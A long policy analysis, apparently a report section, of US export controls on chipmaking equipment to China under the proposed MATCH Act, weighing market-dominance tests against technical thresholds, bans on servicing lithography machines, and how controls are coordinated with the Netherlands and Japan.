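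EUV lithography shows both the strength of this objection and its limits. Allied dominance of EUV is complete, yet SMIC reached 7 nm without it, though at high cost and with fewer working chips. If officials conducting a review under the MATCH Act considered only who makes EUV machines, they would overestimate how much the control hinders China. They would also need to ask how else a factory could do the same job.

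Dallas would not go back to technical thresholds either. He argues that in the most advanced industries, companies gain more from working together than from buying particular products, so any list of products leaves out part of what matters.

### Errors and evasion

Technical thresholds have covered some old machines and missed some important ones. But the Bureau of Industry and Security was able to correct many of these errors because companies compared the published figures with their own products and complained.

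A market-dominance test would produce different errors. If Chinese factories need only three machines of some specialised type each year, Chinese toolmakers may not bother to develop one. The foreign machine would then count as chokepoint equipment even if it has nothing to do with advanced chips. Companies would find such an error harder to challenge than one made under a technical threshold.

People disagree about whether it is worse to control too much or too little. The essay *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China* favours limiting sales of advanced machines to particular Chinese companies, to keep China about two generations, or two to four years, behind. It warns that broader controls would cut the sales that fund American toolmakers' research. FAI worries more about machines that can still be bought legally, because Chinese companies can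 order them through front companies.

The market-dominance test is harder to design around. A toolmaker could move a machine out of 3B001 by changing its overlay from 1.50 to 1.51 nm. Under the market-dominance test, the slightly worse machine would still be chokepoint equipment if China couldn't match it. Chinese buyers would also find it harder to predict which machines to stockpile.

The benefit FAI credits to the MATCH Act, ending evasion through front companies, comes from the countrywide scope of the controls. Congress could extend that scope to the machines in 3B993 without considering what China can make.

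Countrywide controls also leave gaps. Officials would have to make sure that machines sold to the exempt foreign-owned factories in China stayed there.

### Keeping up with technology

Chipmaking improves every year, so a fixed technical threshold goes out of date unless regulators revise it. Triolo points out in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that the October 2022 rules treated 16/14 nm logic chips as advanced when leading chipmakers were already producing 7 and 5 nm chips. The US government also had to keep revising its limits on AI chips. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the limits set in October 2023, and the government restricted the H20 too in April 2025.

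An old threshold can still be right. If a 14 nm chip is good enough for a weapon, it will still be good enough when the industry reaches 2 nm. A threshold needs to change when officials learn more about which chips are dangerous, or when China no longer needs the controlled foreign machine. Progress at the frontier alone is a weaker reason to change it.

A market-dominance test would take account of China's progress only if officials carried out the reviews. The US government updated its chip controls every year from October 2022 but made no substantive update after December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The MATCH Act would set a legal deadline for each annual review. Congress could set the same deadline for technical thresholds, so the deadline is an advantage of the bill, not of the market-dominance test.

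### Companies, courts and other governments

A toolmaker planning a machine for 2030 can aim for a particular overlay, but it can't know how many comparable machines a Chinese rival will be building by then. Under a market-dominance test, the toolmaker's right to sell in China would depend on that rival's success. The April substitute would have required the Bureau to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers explaining any controls it extended to their products, but only after imposing them.

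Thresholds are also less predictable over several years than they seem. The Bureau tightened the rule for immersion machines in the looser overlay band in 2023 and relaxed it about a year later. A company could easily classify its machine under the current rule, but it couldn't count on that classification lasting.

A market-dominance test would be easier for courts to apply than for toolmakers. Officials would have to publish regulations describing the controlled products, so a court hearing a case against an exporter would compare the machine with the description and wouldn't need to study Chinese industry. This would work only if the description were precise, which for many machines means using numbers.

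Other governments can copy a numerical threshold, but to copy a finding about market dominance they would have to accept the US assessment of Chinese industry or make their own. Two careful assessments might disagree about whether a Chinese machine was comparable. A market-dominance test would also fit poorly with Japan's controls, which FAI describes as a licence requirement for all destinations, because the test depends on what particular countries can make.

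However, two governments can adopt the same threshold and still make different licensing decisions. The Dutch government considers applications case by case, so it could approve the export of a machine that American officials would refuse.

### Do controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

The main objection to broad controls is that they help Chinese toolmakers. A chipmaker that can't buy ASML's machine has to try Aishengna's, which brings Aishengna money and the feedback it needs to improve. The objection applies especially to a market-dominance test, because it selects machines for which Chinese toolmakers have few customers.

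China was trying to replace foreign equipment long before the controls tightened. CSIS traces the policy back to a 2006 science plan and a more detailed roadmap of September 2015. The United States began its recent series of chip controls in April 2018, when it restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. The 2015 roadmap already included these targets:

| Equipment | Target | Deadline |
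|---|---|---|
| Process equipment for 90–32 nm chips | 50% Chinese | Before 2020 |
| 90 nm lithography machines | 50% Chinese | Before 2020 |
| Process equipment for 20–14 nm chips | 30% Chinese | Before 2025 |
| Immersion DUV machines | Domestic production | Before 2025 |
| EUV machines | Domestic production | Before 2030 |

China missed the deadline for immersion machines, since Aishengna reportedly began production only in 2026. The targets show that the government didn't need a push from American controls to want its own equipment industry, but not how fast that industry would have grown if chipmakers had remained free to buy foreign machines.

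CSIS also collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Their spending grew very quickly from 2015, well before the main controls, and kept rising after 2021, but more slowly. If the controls had caused a boom in research, growth should have accelerated. CSIS suggests that growth may have slowed because the toolmakers had trouble getting foreign parts and expertise, or because their customers were spending money on stockpiles of foreign machines. The figures again leave out SMEE and Huawei, so they may miss some of the strongest responses to the controls.

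Some evidence also suggests that controls made Chinese companies try harder to develop their own technology. In 2019, before any significant US controls applied to the memory-chip maker YMTC, the company and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to replacing American technology because YMTC feared it would be next. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to US chip controls by doing more research at home. This method relies partly on what executives tell investors, and Chinese executives have good reasons to sound committed to self-reliance.

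Sales figures don't settle the question. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose by roughly three percentage points a year both from 2019 to 2023 and from 2023 to 2025, with no obvious jump after the larger controls of October 2022. But some controls were already in force in 2019, so these figures include no period before controls for comparison.

Comparing industries doesn't settle whether controls speed up Chinese progress either, because governments tend to control the technologies that are hardest to build. China came to dominate equipment for making solar cells, which the United States didn't control, and remains far behind in EUV lithography machines, which it hasn't been able to buy since 2019. That seems to count against the idea, but EUV machines are also much harder to build. CSIS itself attributes the pattern more to technical difficulty and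 market conditions than to the controls.

The evidence suggests that the controls both raised Chinese demand for domestic machines and made those machines harder to build. One more control would probably add little to the Chinese government's determination to develop domestic machines, since Chinese companies already expect to lose access to foreign ones. But it could help a single toolmaker a lot. For example, a ban on the NXT:1980i would bring Aishengna customers that now prefer ASML's machines.

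### Toolmakers' revenue and research

Lost sales could also reduce allied toolmakers' research. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $20 billion, including $6 billion from China, and spends 12% of its revenue on research. If it lost half its Chinese sales and kept spending the same percentage, its research budget would fall by $360 million a year.

Losses of this kind did not appear in total sales up to 2024. CSIS found that the combined Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, although the 2024 figure was an estimate. Revenue at ASML and Tokyo Electron also grew faster in China than elsewhere.

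Much of that growth came from stockpiling. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to absorb the machines they had bought. Some of the sales therefore replaced later ones rather than adding to the total. In 2025 revenue in China fell at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron but rose at Lam.

Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects the controls to cripple American toolmakers. He cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls imposed "significant costs" on the American firms that produce the controlled technologies. He also cites a different CSIS study, which concluded that the controls were hurting US companies' market share and accelerating China's relative gains. Researchers at CSIS therefore disagree with one another. CSIS's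 figures on research spending cover only Chinese toolmakers, so they can't show whether American research has suffered.

Toolmakers may recover some of the lost sales in other countries. ASML's finance chief said in July 2024 that the company forecasts demand from the number of wafers the world needs, wherever chipmakers produce them. If a factory in China can't buy an advanced machine, one in Taiwan or the United States may buy it instead. This is less likely for older machines because, according to CSIS, many foreign chipmakers avoid investing in older chips for fear of Chinese overcapacity. A market-dominance test would cover more older equipment than the present thresholds, so toolmakers would probably recover a smaller share of the sales it blocked.

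The controls have had a clearer effect on where American toolmakers build their machines. In 2016 the three American companies' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times the value of all U.S. exports of such equipment to China. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, so the companies were shipping most of the machines from other countries. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way to avoid controls on goods shipped from the United States.

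### When China catches up

Under a pure market-dominance test, the control on an allied machine ends if a Chinese toolmaker makes a successful rival, and Chinese factories can buy the allied machine again. China's subsidies would then have produced a domestic supplier and restored access to imports.

By that stage the control may not be worth much, because China would lose little without the imports, but the remaining gap could still matter. Suppose Chinese chipmakers want 400 machines a year and Chinese toolmakers build 300 comparable ones. Under the Senate's 75% rule, the allied machine would stop being chokepoint equipment. Imports could then supply the missing 100, giving Chinese factories a third more machines. If those factories made chips for AI or weapons, the United States would have given up a useful control.

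The Bureau faced a similar case with the dry etching machines it decontrolled in 2015, which were available particularly in China, according to *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*. Entry 3B001 now covers more advanced etching machines, which the United States could still control because officials could describe how they differed from the kind China already made.

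### Combining the two tests

The June version of the MATCH Act already combines the tests, with a fixed minimum list that officials can add to. Toolmakers would know whether the most important machines were controlled. Officials could still respond to a dependence that nobody had noticed, such as China's reliance on a component it can't make.

This design's weakness is that the list can't shrink. If Aishengna built large numbers of a machine that matched the NXT:1980i, the US rules would still block ASML's machine, so Aishengna would face no competition in China. A better version would let officials remove a machine if they found both that China had a comparable supply and that allied sales would add little to China's advanced chip production.

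Annual reviews would correct some mistakes, but a regular timetable encourages stockpiling. CSIS thinks Chinese chipmakers bought early partly because the US government had said it would update its controls every year. New decisions could take effect immediately to prevent this, but toolmakers would then have no time to adjust.

An expiry date would make Congress look at the evidence again after five years. It would also give Chinese chipmakers a date to wait for and allied governments less reason to pass permanent laws. The April substitute would have preserved any "action, proceeding, or obligation" that began before the Act expired. It isn't clear whether that would include the export regulations themselves.

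Officials could also choose the tools by market dominance and describe them with technical thresholds. Suppose they found that Chinese toolmakers could supply enough machines to etch holes up to 40 times as deep as they are wide, but none that could exceed that ratio. The regulation could then cover any machine that can etch beyond 40:1. Toolmakers could check their own products against the rule, courts could apply it, and the Dutch and Japanese governments could copy it. If Chinese toolmakers later reached 60:1 in volume, officials would raise the limit to 60:1.

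This design would make evasion less harmful. A foreign toolmaker could still sell a machine that reached only 39:1, but China could already make an equivalent. China would also gain less from its subsidies, since each success would lift controls only on the machines it had learned to make, not on the whole product type.

Officials would still need reliable evidence about Chinese machines and would have to update the figures often. Triolo's proposals for a standing technical advisory process and regular revisions of thresholds would help with both. Officials would also have to decide separately whether the machines beyond the limit help make chips that matter for AI or military use, because China's inability to make a machine doesn't show that the machine is useful for making such chips.

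## What does controlling servicing add to controlling sales?

A ban on sales stops China from buying more foreign machines but doesn't affect the ones it already has. According to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, ASML's support could keep an immersion machine in China working for up to 30 years. Supporters of servicing controls want those machines to wear out sooner.

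### What servicing involves

Chip factories run their lithography machines day and night. A machine that processes 300 wafers an hour loses 7,200 wafers of output if it stops for a day, and the rest of the production line may have to wait. According to ChinaTalk, this is why ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories.

An immersion machine needs specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Engineers replace parts as they wear out, including the excimer laser, which produces the deep ultraviolet light. The new laser comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan, and an ASML engineer usually installs it. Engineers also recalibrate the machine to keep its overlay within limits, update its software and diagnose faults.

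Service also includes advice. In an interview for TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023), Shen Bo, ASML's president for China, said that his staff help factories adjust their processes to get the most from each machine. Customers often call them at two or three in the morning. By the time of the interview, ASML had over 1,600 employees in mainland China, up from about 500 in early 2018. It also had 12 warehouse and logistics centres, a training centre and a repair centre there.

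### The machines already in China

Shen said ASML would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and measuring machines in China by the end of 2023. ASML has been delivering machines there since 1988, so some of the oldest may no longer be running. Many of the others are dry lithography machines or measuring equipment.

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that China has 350 immersion machines, worth more than $25 billion. Its author is pseudonymous and claims 30 years of experience in lithography. The American Enterprise Institute says only that there are "several hundred". Many of the machines are nearly new. McGuire reports that China bought 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022 but 90 in 2024, about a quarter of the estimated total.

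China would need only a few of these machines to make its AI chips. The American Enterprise Institute puts Huawei's target for 2026 at 1.6 million processor chips and estimates that one immersion machine could expose wafers at most 2.4 million times a year. A rough calculation shows how many machines that target requires:

- Suppose a wafer holds 60 large chips and 20% of them work, the low figure that the institute gives for SMIC's 5 nm process. Each wafer then yields 12 good chips, and Huawei needs about 133,000 wafers.
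- A 7 nm chip has more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of its layers need two to four passes each. That makes roughly 100 passes per wafer, or 13 million in total.
- A machine working at half its maximum rate manages 1.2 million passes a year, so about 11 machines would be enough.

This leaves out the memory chips that AI processors need. Even so, it suggests that China could reserve its best engineers and scarcest parts for a small share of its machines and let others fail.

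### How quickly would an unserviced fleet decline?

Without servicing, machines would break down more often and take longer to repair. A machine that went from running 90% of the time to 60% would lose a third of its output. Machines that still worked would also become less accurate.

Poor accuracy would affect advanced chips first. Older chips tolerate modest overlay errors, as Tom's Hardware explains, but the multi-patterning used to make advanced chips does not. If a chip needs 36 precise exposures and each succeeds 99.5% of the time, about 83% of the chips will work. If the success rate for each exposure falls to 98%, only 48% will. For a simpler chip with five precise exposures, the same change reduces the yield only from 98% to 90%. A factory could therefore use a worn machine to make simpler chips instead of scrapping it.

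Published estimates of the decline differ widely:

| Source | Expected effect | Time | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Immersion fleet degrades significantly | One year | ASML has to maintain the machines about every six months |
| Experts cited by ChinaTalk | Machines stop working | Within a year | None |
| FDD Action | Huawei's fleet becomes obsolete | "Within a few years" | The machines need constant servicing by their makers |
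| McGuire | Advanced production probably degrades | No date | China probably can't run the machines without ASML |
| ChinaTalk's own view | Factories keep running but struggle to get parts | No date | Chinese engineers already do much of the work |

CNAS, citing a single manufacturing expert, says the machines need maintenance every six months, and adds that only ASML can do it. The American Enterprise Institute gives the same interval but says only that ASML "often" does the work. If CNAS is right, a machine would miss two rounds of maintenance in a year without ASML. Its performance would probably decline somewhat, but the interval doesn't show how long it could run without maintenance.

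CNAS, McGuire and FDD Action all favour tighter controls. None of the estimates in the table cites failure rates from machines that lost their maker's support.

The speed of the decline matters because UBS forecasts, according to The Next Web, that China will produce its own immersion machines in high volume in two to five years. If the present fleet failed within a year, chipmakers would wait one to four years for domestic replacements. If it lasted three years, the wait would be at most two years, and there might be none.

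### The present rules

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted servicing by "US persons", which include American citizens and permanent residents as well as companies. McGuire says the restriction covered any equipment at an advanced Chinese chip factory, and that every American company then stopped both on-site and remote support at those factories.

SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line, kept running after it was cut off from all American technology. McGuire reports that factories like it have expanded and improved their yields, and he attributes much of this to machines and maintenance from allied companies. But an allied company like ASML presumably did not repair etching machines made by Lam Research, an American company, so SMIC must have found another way to maintain its American machines or replaced them.

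SMIC's experience is the closest thing to a real test of a servicing ban, and it is evidence against the fastest estimates of decline. The test is imperfect because SMIC kept ASML's help with lithography equipment, which is probably the hardest to maintain. Fujian Jinhua, which halted operations, was in a weaker position because it lost ASML's help as well and was still starting up its plant.

Dutch and Japanese rules are looser. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that allies "largely do not restrict servicing", and that allied companies still had staff at SMIC and Huawei factories. ChinaTalk adds that both governments allow their companies to service machines they could no longer sell. Allied governments control parts somewhat more tightly. They restrict components specially designed for machines under countrywide control but, according to McGuire, not other components.

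American rules also limit ASML's servicing in China. In 2024 its then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that ASML could service a limited number of restricted machines there only if it used no American content. It could install and service everything else it had sold in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. American content can include software, so ASML might be allowed to send a Dutch engineer to a restricted machine but not to install an update.

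### What the MATCH Act counts as servicing

The U.S. House of Representatives' April substitute defines servicing as "any servicing of equipment or components, whether in-person or remote". Many of its examples involve work on the machine itself, such as installation, calibration, repair, refurbishing, testing, diagnosis and software updates. Others involve helping the people who use it, including training, troubleshooting, technical assistance, process adjustments and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance".

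Under this definition, servicing includes a video call with an engineer in the Netherlands or a course at ASML's training centre. For a factory trying to make 7 nm chips on machines its rivals use for simpler ones, advice on process adjustments could matter as much as repairs. Because installation also counts, a toolmaker could need a licence to set up a machine that a Chinese factory has already bought but not yet unpacked.

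The substitute also suggests a legal basis for controlling foreign engineers. An existing US rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids people to service or use an item they know was exported illegally. McGuire wants the government to issue guidance that advanced Chinese factories have probably acquired illegally exported equipment, so that any company would need a licence to work on machines there.

### How strict would the licensing be?

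The April substitute sets a presumption of denial for exports to advanced Chinese factories. It also requires a licence for servicing but does not directly state how officials should review applications. If no other provision limited them, officials could approve every servicing application.

A reporting clause suggests a stricter policy. It would require officials to certify to Congress each year that servicing at these factories requires an American or allied licence and that applications "are reviewed under the same standard". The paragraph before it describes the presumption of denial for exports, so "the same standard" most naturally means that servicing applications face that presumption too, though it could mean only that American and allied officials must use the same standard as each other. According to Stan, the December text also requires a licence for servicing at Chinese chip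 factories.

Even a lenient licensing policy could prevent a lot of servicing, because a factory needs help as soon as a machine fails. If a licence took 30 days, a machine that normally processes 300 wafers an hour would miss 216,000 wafers while the factory waited. Officials could avoid this delay by approving a year's maintenance in advance, but the substitute doesn't require them to.

Spare parts would be harder to get than labour. The substitute treats a part as an export, so a part for an advanced factory would face a presumption of denial even if officials had approved an engineer's visit. If the part were denied, the engineer could recalibrate a machine but not replace its laser.

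ChinaTalk finds it unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still supply lasers if ASML had to stop work. The April wording would cover a laser sent to an advanced factory if the laser contained American parts or a chip made with American equipment. For other Chinese factories, coverage would depend largely on whether officials decided that light sources were chokepoint equipment.

### Factories that foreign companies own

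The substitute exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China only if the owner's ultimate parent also has its headquarters outside the countries of concern.

For example, the exemption would cover a memory-chip factory that a South Korean company already runs in China. The factory would lose the exemption if a Chinese company bought it, and a factory the South Korean company built later would not qualify. A new building on the existing site is a harder case because US rules already treat each building as a separate facility.

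The substitute may also contain a drafting error. Its definition of countrywide controls excludes "exports" to these factories but does not mention servicing there. Read literally, it would let ASML deliver an immersion machine to the Korean factory but require a licence to install it. Congress probably didn't intend this, and Stan describes foreign-owned factories as exempt under the December text.

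### Controlling the machine or the factory

A servicing rule can depend on the machine or on the factory that houses it. The American Enterprise Institute wants it to depend on the machine's technical specifications, so that a factory missing from the Entity List can't maintain machines capable of making advanced chips. The American rule of 2022 depends on the factory. The April substitute combines the two approaches by requiring a licence to service chokepoint equipment anywhere in China and to service anything in an advanced factory.

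The table shows which machines would need a licence for servicing under a threshold like the one in 3B001, under the substitute's rule for chokepoint equipment, and under its rule for advanced factories.

| Machine and location | Overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Chokepoint equipment | Advanced factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i, advanced factory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NXT:1980i, advanced factory | No | Yes | Yes |
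| NXT:1980i, Chinese factory for older chips | No | Yes | No |
| i-line machine, advanced factory | No | Only if officials find no comparable Chinese supply | Yes |
| i-line machine, Chinese factory for older chips | No | Only if officials find no comparable Chinese supply | No |

A technical threshold that kept the present overlay limit in 3B001 would miss many of the machines that matter most. The American Enterprise Institute believes that most of the immersion machines China bought in 2024 belong to the NXT:1980 series, which SMIC and others can use to make 7 nm chips. Its own proposal would therefore need a looser limit.

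The rule for advanced factories covers far more equipment because it applies to anything that US export rules cover or could cover. That includes etching machines, pumps and, if the rule is read literally, office printers. Losing support for an old cleaning machine could disrupt a factory as much as losing support for a newer one.

This rule's weakness is that officials have to identify the advanced factories, which can be difficult. At SMIC, for example, an enclosed bridge connects an advanced building to one that makes older chips. If officials treated the two buildings as separate factories, ASML could service machines in the older-chip building without a factory-based licence, even though those machines could still process wafers from the advanced building.

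The substitute partly avoids this problem by also covering facilities of certain companies, which ChinaTalk identifies as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if they were under US end-use or end-user controls on 1 January 2026. The wording is unclear about whether the controls must apply to the company or to the particular facility. If they only have to apply to the company, the rule could cover SMIC factories that make only older chips.

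### Repair without the toolmaker

The main practical objection is that China could learn to service the machines itself. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers in China from the local workforce, and toolmakers often use subcontractors. If the companies left, Chinese factories could offer the same people higher pay to keep doing the work. US officials would have little power over a Chinese engineer working for a Chinese company in China. ASML may still send specialists from the Netherlands for some jobs, who would be harder to replace.

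Parts would probably be a bigger problem than labour. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply light sources, and ChinaTalk reports that unauthorised suppliers sell many other parts, sometimes made from leaked designs. Factories could also take parts from machines they can spare. But a replacement has to be good enough to maintain overlay, and Chinese optics are still behind those from Zeiss.

Allies would have 150 days to match US controls, which would also give factories time to prepare. If ASML services each machine every six months, about four-fifths of the fleet would be due for maintenance in that period, and factories could ask ASML to service the rest early. They could also stock up on lasers and other parts that wear out. Factories would need to take delivery of these parts before the deadline, because the April substitute also controls transfers within China. Moving a part from one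 of ASML's Chinese warehouses to an advanced factory could then require a licence.

CNAS argues that a servicing ban would still slow China down. China has few top lithography engineers, and those repairing ASML's machines would have less time to develop Chinese ones.

### What would Chinese engineers learn?

@lithos_graphein expects the opposite, because repairing ASML's machines would teach Chinese engineers how to build their own. If ASML had to leave, Shanghai Aishengna could take over servicing 350 immersion machines and study them part by part. @lithos_graphein worries even more about the data the machines produce as they run. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, and even the factories can't see it. A Chinese toolmaker with access to it could improve its own machines much faster.

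China can already take used machines apart and hire former ASML staff. A servicing ban would also give its engineers the chance to work on hundreds of machines in regular production, where they could see how parts fail and whether a repair improves the chips. The argument about data depends on those engineers getting past whatever now keeps the data from the factories. Otherwise, they would learn much less than @lithos_graphein fears.

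CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) replies that Chinese engineers already learn from foreign companies' sales and servicing. Both arguments may be right, because they apply to different engineers. ASML's staff teach engineers at chip factories how to run the machines well, while a servicing ban would give engineers at Chinese toolmakers a reason to learn how the machines work inside. A ban would probably hurt Chinese chipmakers in the short run but help Chinese toolmakers later.

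ASML makes a similar argument about the MATCH Act as a whole. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the Act would speed up Chinese development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it has a financial reason to make this argument.

A ban could also leave foreign governments knowing less about Chinese factories. Engineers who visit every week can see which machines are running and may notice if one has moved. The Bureau of Industry and Security has pointed to these engineers when asked about resale. But having engineers there didn't stop SMIC from making 7 nm chips, and it helps governments only if the companies report what their engineers see.

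### Older chips and existing contracts

Chinese factories also make many of the ordinary chips in cars and household appliances. McGuire puts China's share of world production of these chips, which he defines as 28 nm and older, at 34% in 2023 and a projected 47% in 2027. Most Chinese production lines still use ASML or Nikon lithography machines, according to a supply chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. If those machines broke down, manufacturers outside China could face shortages.

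McGuire wants tighter controls partly to slow China's growth in older chips. A sales ban limits new factories, which gives buyers time to find other suppliers as demand grows. But a servicing ban could disable existing factories that foreign manufacturers already depend on, reducing supply before anyone had built replacements.

Servicing controls would also disrupt existing contracts. The April substitute has no exception for service agreements signed before the Act became law, so a toolmaker that couldn't get a licence would have to stop work it had promised. American companies stopped such work in 2022, which shows that contracts need not prevent a ban. But customers may be more reluctant to buy from a toolmaker whose government could stop it from servicing its tools.

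Toolmakers would lose revenue too, though probably less than some accounts suggest. ChinaTalk says that servicing in China can provide as much as 25% of an allied company's income. That figure is too high for ASML, which earned €5.62 billion from servicing and upgrading machines worldwide in 2023, about a fifth of its total sales.

A licence requirement could reduce the harm to older-chip production if officials used it selectively. They could approve routine repairs at factories that make chips for cars while refusing upgrades, process advice and anything for an advanced factory. ASML's engineers would then keep servicing many of the company's machines, and Aishengna would have fewer to take over. But officials would still have to check that the factories they approved weren't making advanced chips.

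## How have allied controls been coordinated, and what could Washington impose alone?

A ban on selling or servicing chipmaking equipment achieves little if the buyer can turn to another country's toolmakers. Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron have 80–85% of the world market, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Chen and Tozzi argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2026) that the United States must rally its partners to keep militarily important machines from China. Until now, US officials have mostly relied on persuasion. The MATCH Act would give other countries a deadline and apply US rules to companies from those that miss it.

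### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement was not enough

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom, where any member could block another's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996. Wassenaar's 42 members share lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but each government decides for itself which exports to allow.

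Wassenaar's founding members agreed that it would not target any particular state, so it is poorly suited to a policy aimed at China. Changes to its lists also require consensus, and Russia, which is a member, had little reason to help slow China's chip industry. Cooperation became even harder after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The members normally revise the lists only once a year.

The United States could still build on Wassenaar's control lists. They already included EUV machines, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export one.

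### From one machine to a shared list

The Dutch government gave ASML a licence in 2018 to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. Reuters reported in January 2020 that US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They checked whether American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, which would have given them jurisdiction over the sale under the de minimis rule, and found that the parts did not. The officials then lobbied the Dutch government, which did not renew the licence when it expired in mid-2019.

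That case was easy to coordinate because it involved one kind of machine from one company and required no new law. The US rule of October 2022 was much harder to match. It covered many kinds of equipment, and the United States issued it alone, so American toolmakers lost sales that their foreign rivals could still make.

In late January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment. They never published its terms, but both allies introduced new controls that year:

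- **Japan** began to require licences for 23 kinds of equipment on 23 July 2023. Eleven were for deposition, and the others were for cleaning, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection.
- **The Netherlands** followed on 1 September 2023 with controls on the newer immersion machines, some deposition machines and equipment related to EUV masks. It let ASML ship some of the immersion machines until the end of the year.

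In 2024 Japan extended its control list to cover electron microscopes for examining chips, as well as technology for the newest type of transistor. The Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its list in April 2025.

The Dutch extension of September 2024 shows how American pressure can work. In late 2023 the United States had claimed jurisdiction over some sales of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, two older immersion machines that ASML could still sell without a Dutch licence. The US rule exempted machines from any country that put them on its own control list. The Dutch government then listed both models, so ASML could apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. The MATCH Act would use the same kind of pressure on a much larger scale.

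In December 2024 the United States introduced its foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The rule still applies to machines made in countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, even if the manufacturer is a subsidiary of a Dutch or Japanese company. The exemption rewarded the two allies for having similar controls, but it left the United States dependent on them to close any remaining gaps.

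The committee's leaders had already written to both governments in October 2024 to complain about delays, warning that the controls would lose their effect if updates took "a year or more".

### What each government controls now

The three governments agree most closely on the most advanced machines. They differ more on older machines and on sales to particular Chinese companies.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
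|---|---|---|---|
| Listed equipment | Over three dozen kinds under countrywide control, plus others that depend on the buyer | EUV and most immersion machines, and some deposition, measuring and inspection equipment | The 23 kinds listed in 2023, plus later additions |
| Destinations that need a licence | China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Everywhere outside the European Union | Everywhere, with simpler licensing for friendly countries |
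| Controls on particular buyers | The Entity List, and any item for an advanced chip factory | Some specified machines | Some specified machines |
| Review of sales to China | Strict for advanced factories, generally case by case for older ones | Case by case | Individual licences |

American and allied controls differ most in how they restrict buyers. An American toolmaker needs a licence to sell even an ordinary cleaning machine to an advanced Chinese factory. Tokyo Electron can generally sell a similar machine to the same factory if the machine isn't on Japan's list. The committee found that no ally had restricted all equipment and services for the Chinese companies that the United States considers most dangerous.

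The Dutch government now requires a licence to sell the NXT:1980i to any buyer in China, which looks stricter than the US rule. But it can approve sales to factories that make older chips, so in practice much of the Chinese industry can still buy the machine.

American officials have also approved many sales to listed companies. SMIC joined the Entity List in December 2020. From January 2021 to December 2024, one toolmaker made 196 applications to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 110 and refused 22. The rest were still pending or had been returned without a decision. Another toolmaker made 66 applications, of which the Bureau approved 39 and refused five. The committee thinks these sales very likely did not involve advanced equipment. Even so, they make it harder for Washington to treat each Dutch approval as a breach of a common policy.

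### Did business move to Dutch and Japanese companies?

The five toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in their 2024 financial years, 66% more than in 2022, according to the committee. China's share of their worldwide revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. The share reached 44% for Tokyo Electron and 36% for both ASML and Applied Materials, as Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reported.

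Annual accounts show which companies gained. The table converts the figures into dollars at the committee's exchange rates and rounds them to the nearest billion, so the columns may not add up exactly.

| Sales to China, by financial year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | $15bn | $15bn | $21bn |
| ASML | $3bn | $8bn | $12bn |
| Tokyo Electron | $4bn | $4bn | $6bn |
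| Total | $23bn | $27bn | $38bn |

The American companies' share of these sales fell from about two-thirds to just over half, and nearly all of the lost share went to ASML. Few of ASML's extra sales can have been taken directly from American companies, because none of them makes lithography machines that compete with ASML's. ASML was also filling Chinese orders left over from earlier years, and buyers were stocking up before the Dutch rules took effect. Tokyo Electron is a better test of whether business moved to the allies, because it competes directly with the American companies. Its sales grew only a little faster than theirs.

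Sales to restricted companies are stronger evidence of a shift. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that in 2024, Chinese companies already on at least one of three US government lists bought $786 million of equipment from the three American toolmakers, $1.23 billion from Tokyo Electron and $2.98 billion from ASML.

American sales to these companies had fallen by 56% since 2022, which implies a drop of about $1 billion from $1.8 billion. Dutch and Japanese sales to them more than tripled over the same period to $4.2 billion, an increase of at least $2.8 billion. Some of that growth may have replaced American sales, but it was nearly three times the American loss, and more than two-thirds of the 2024 total came from ASML.

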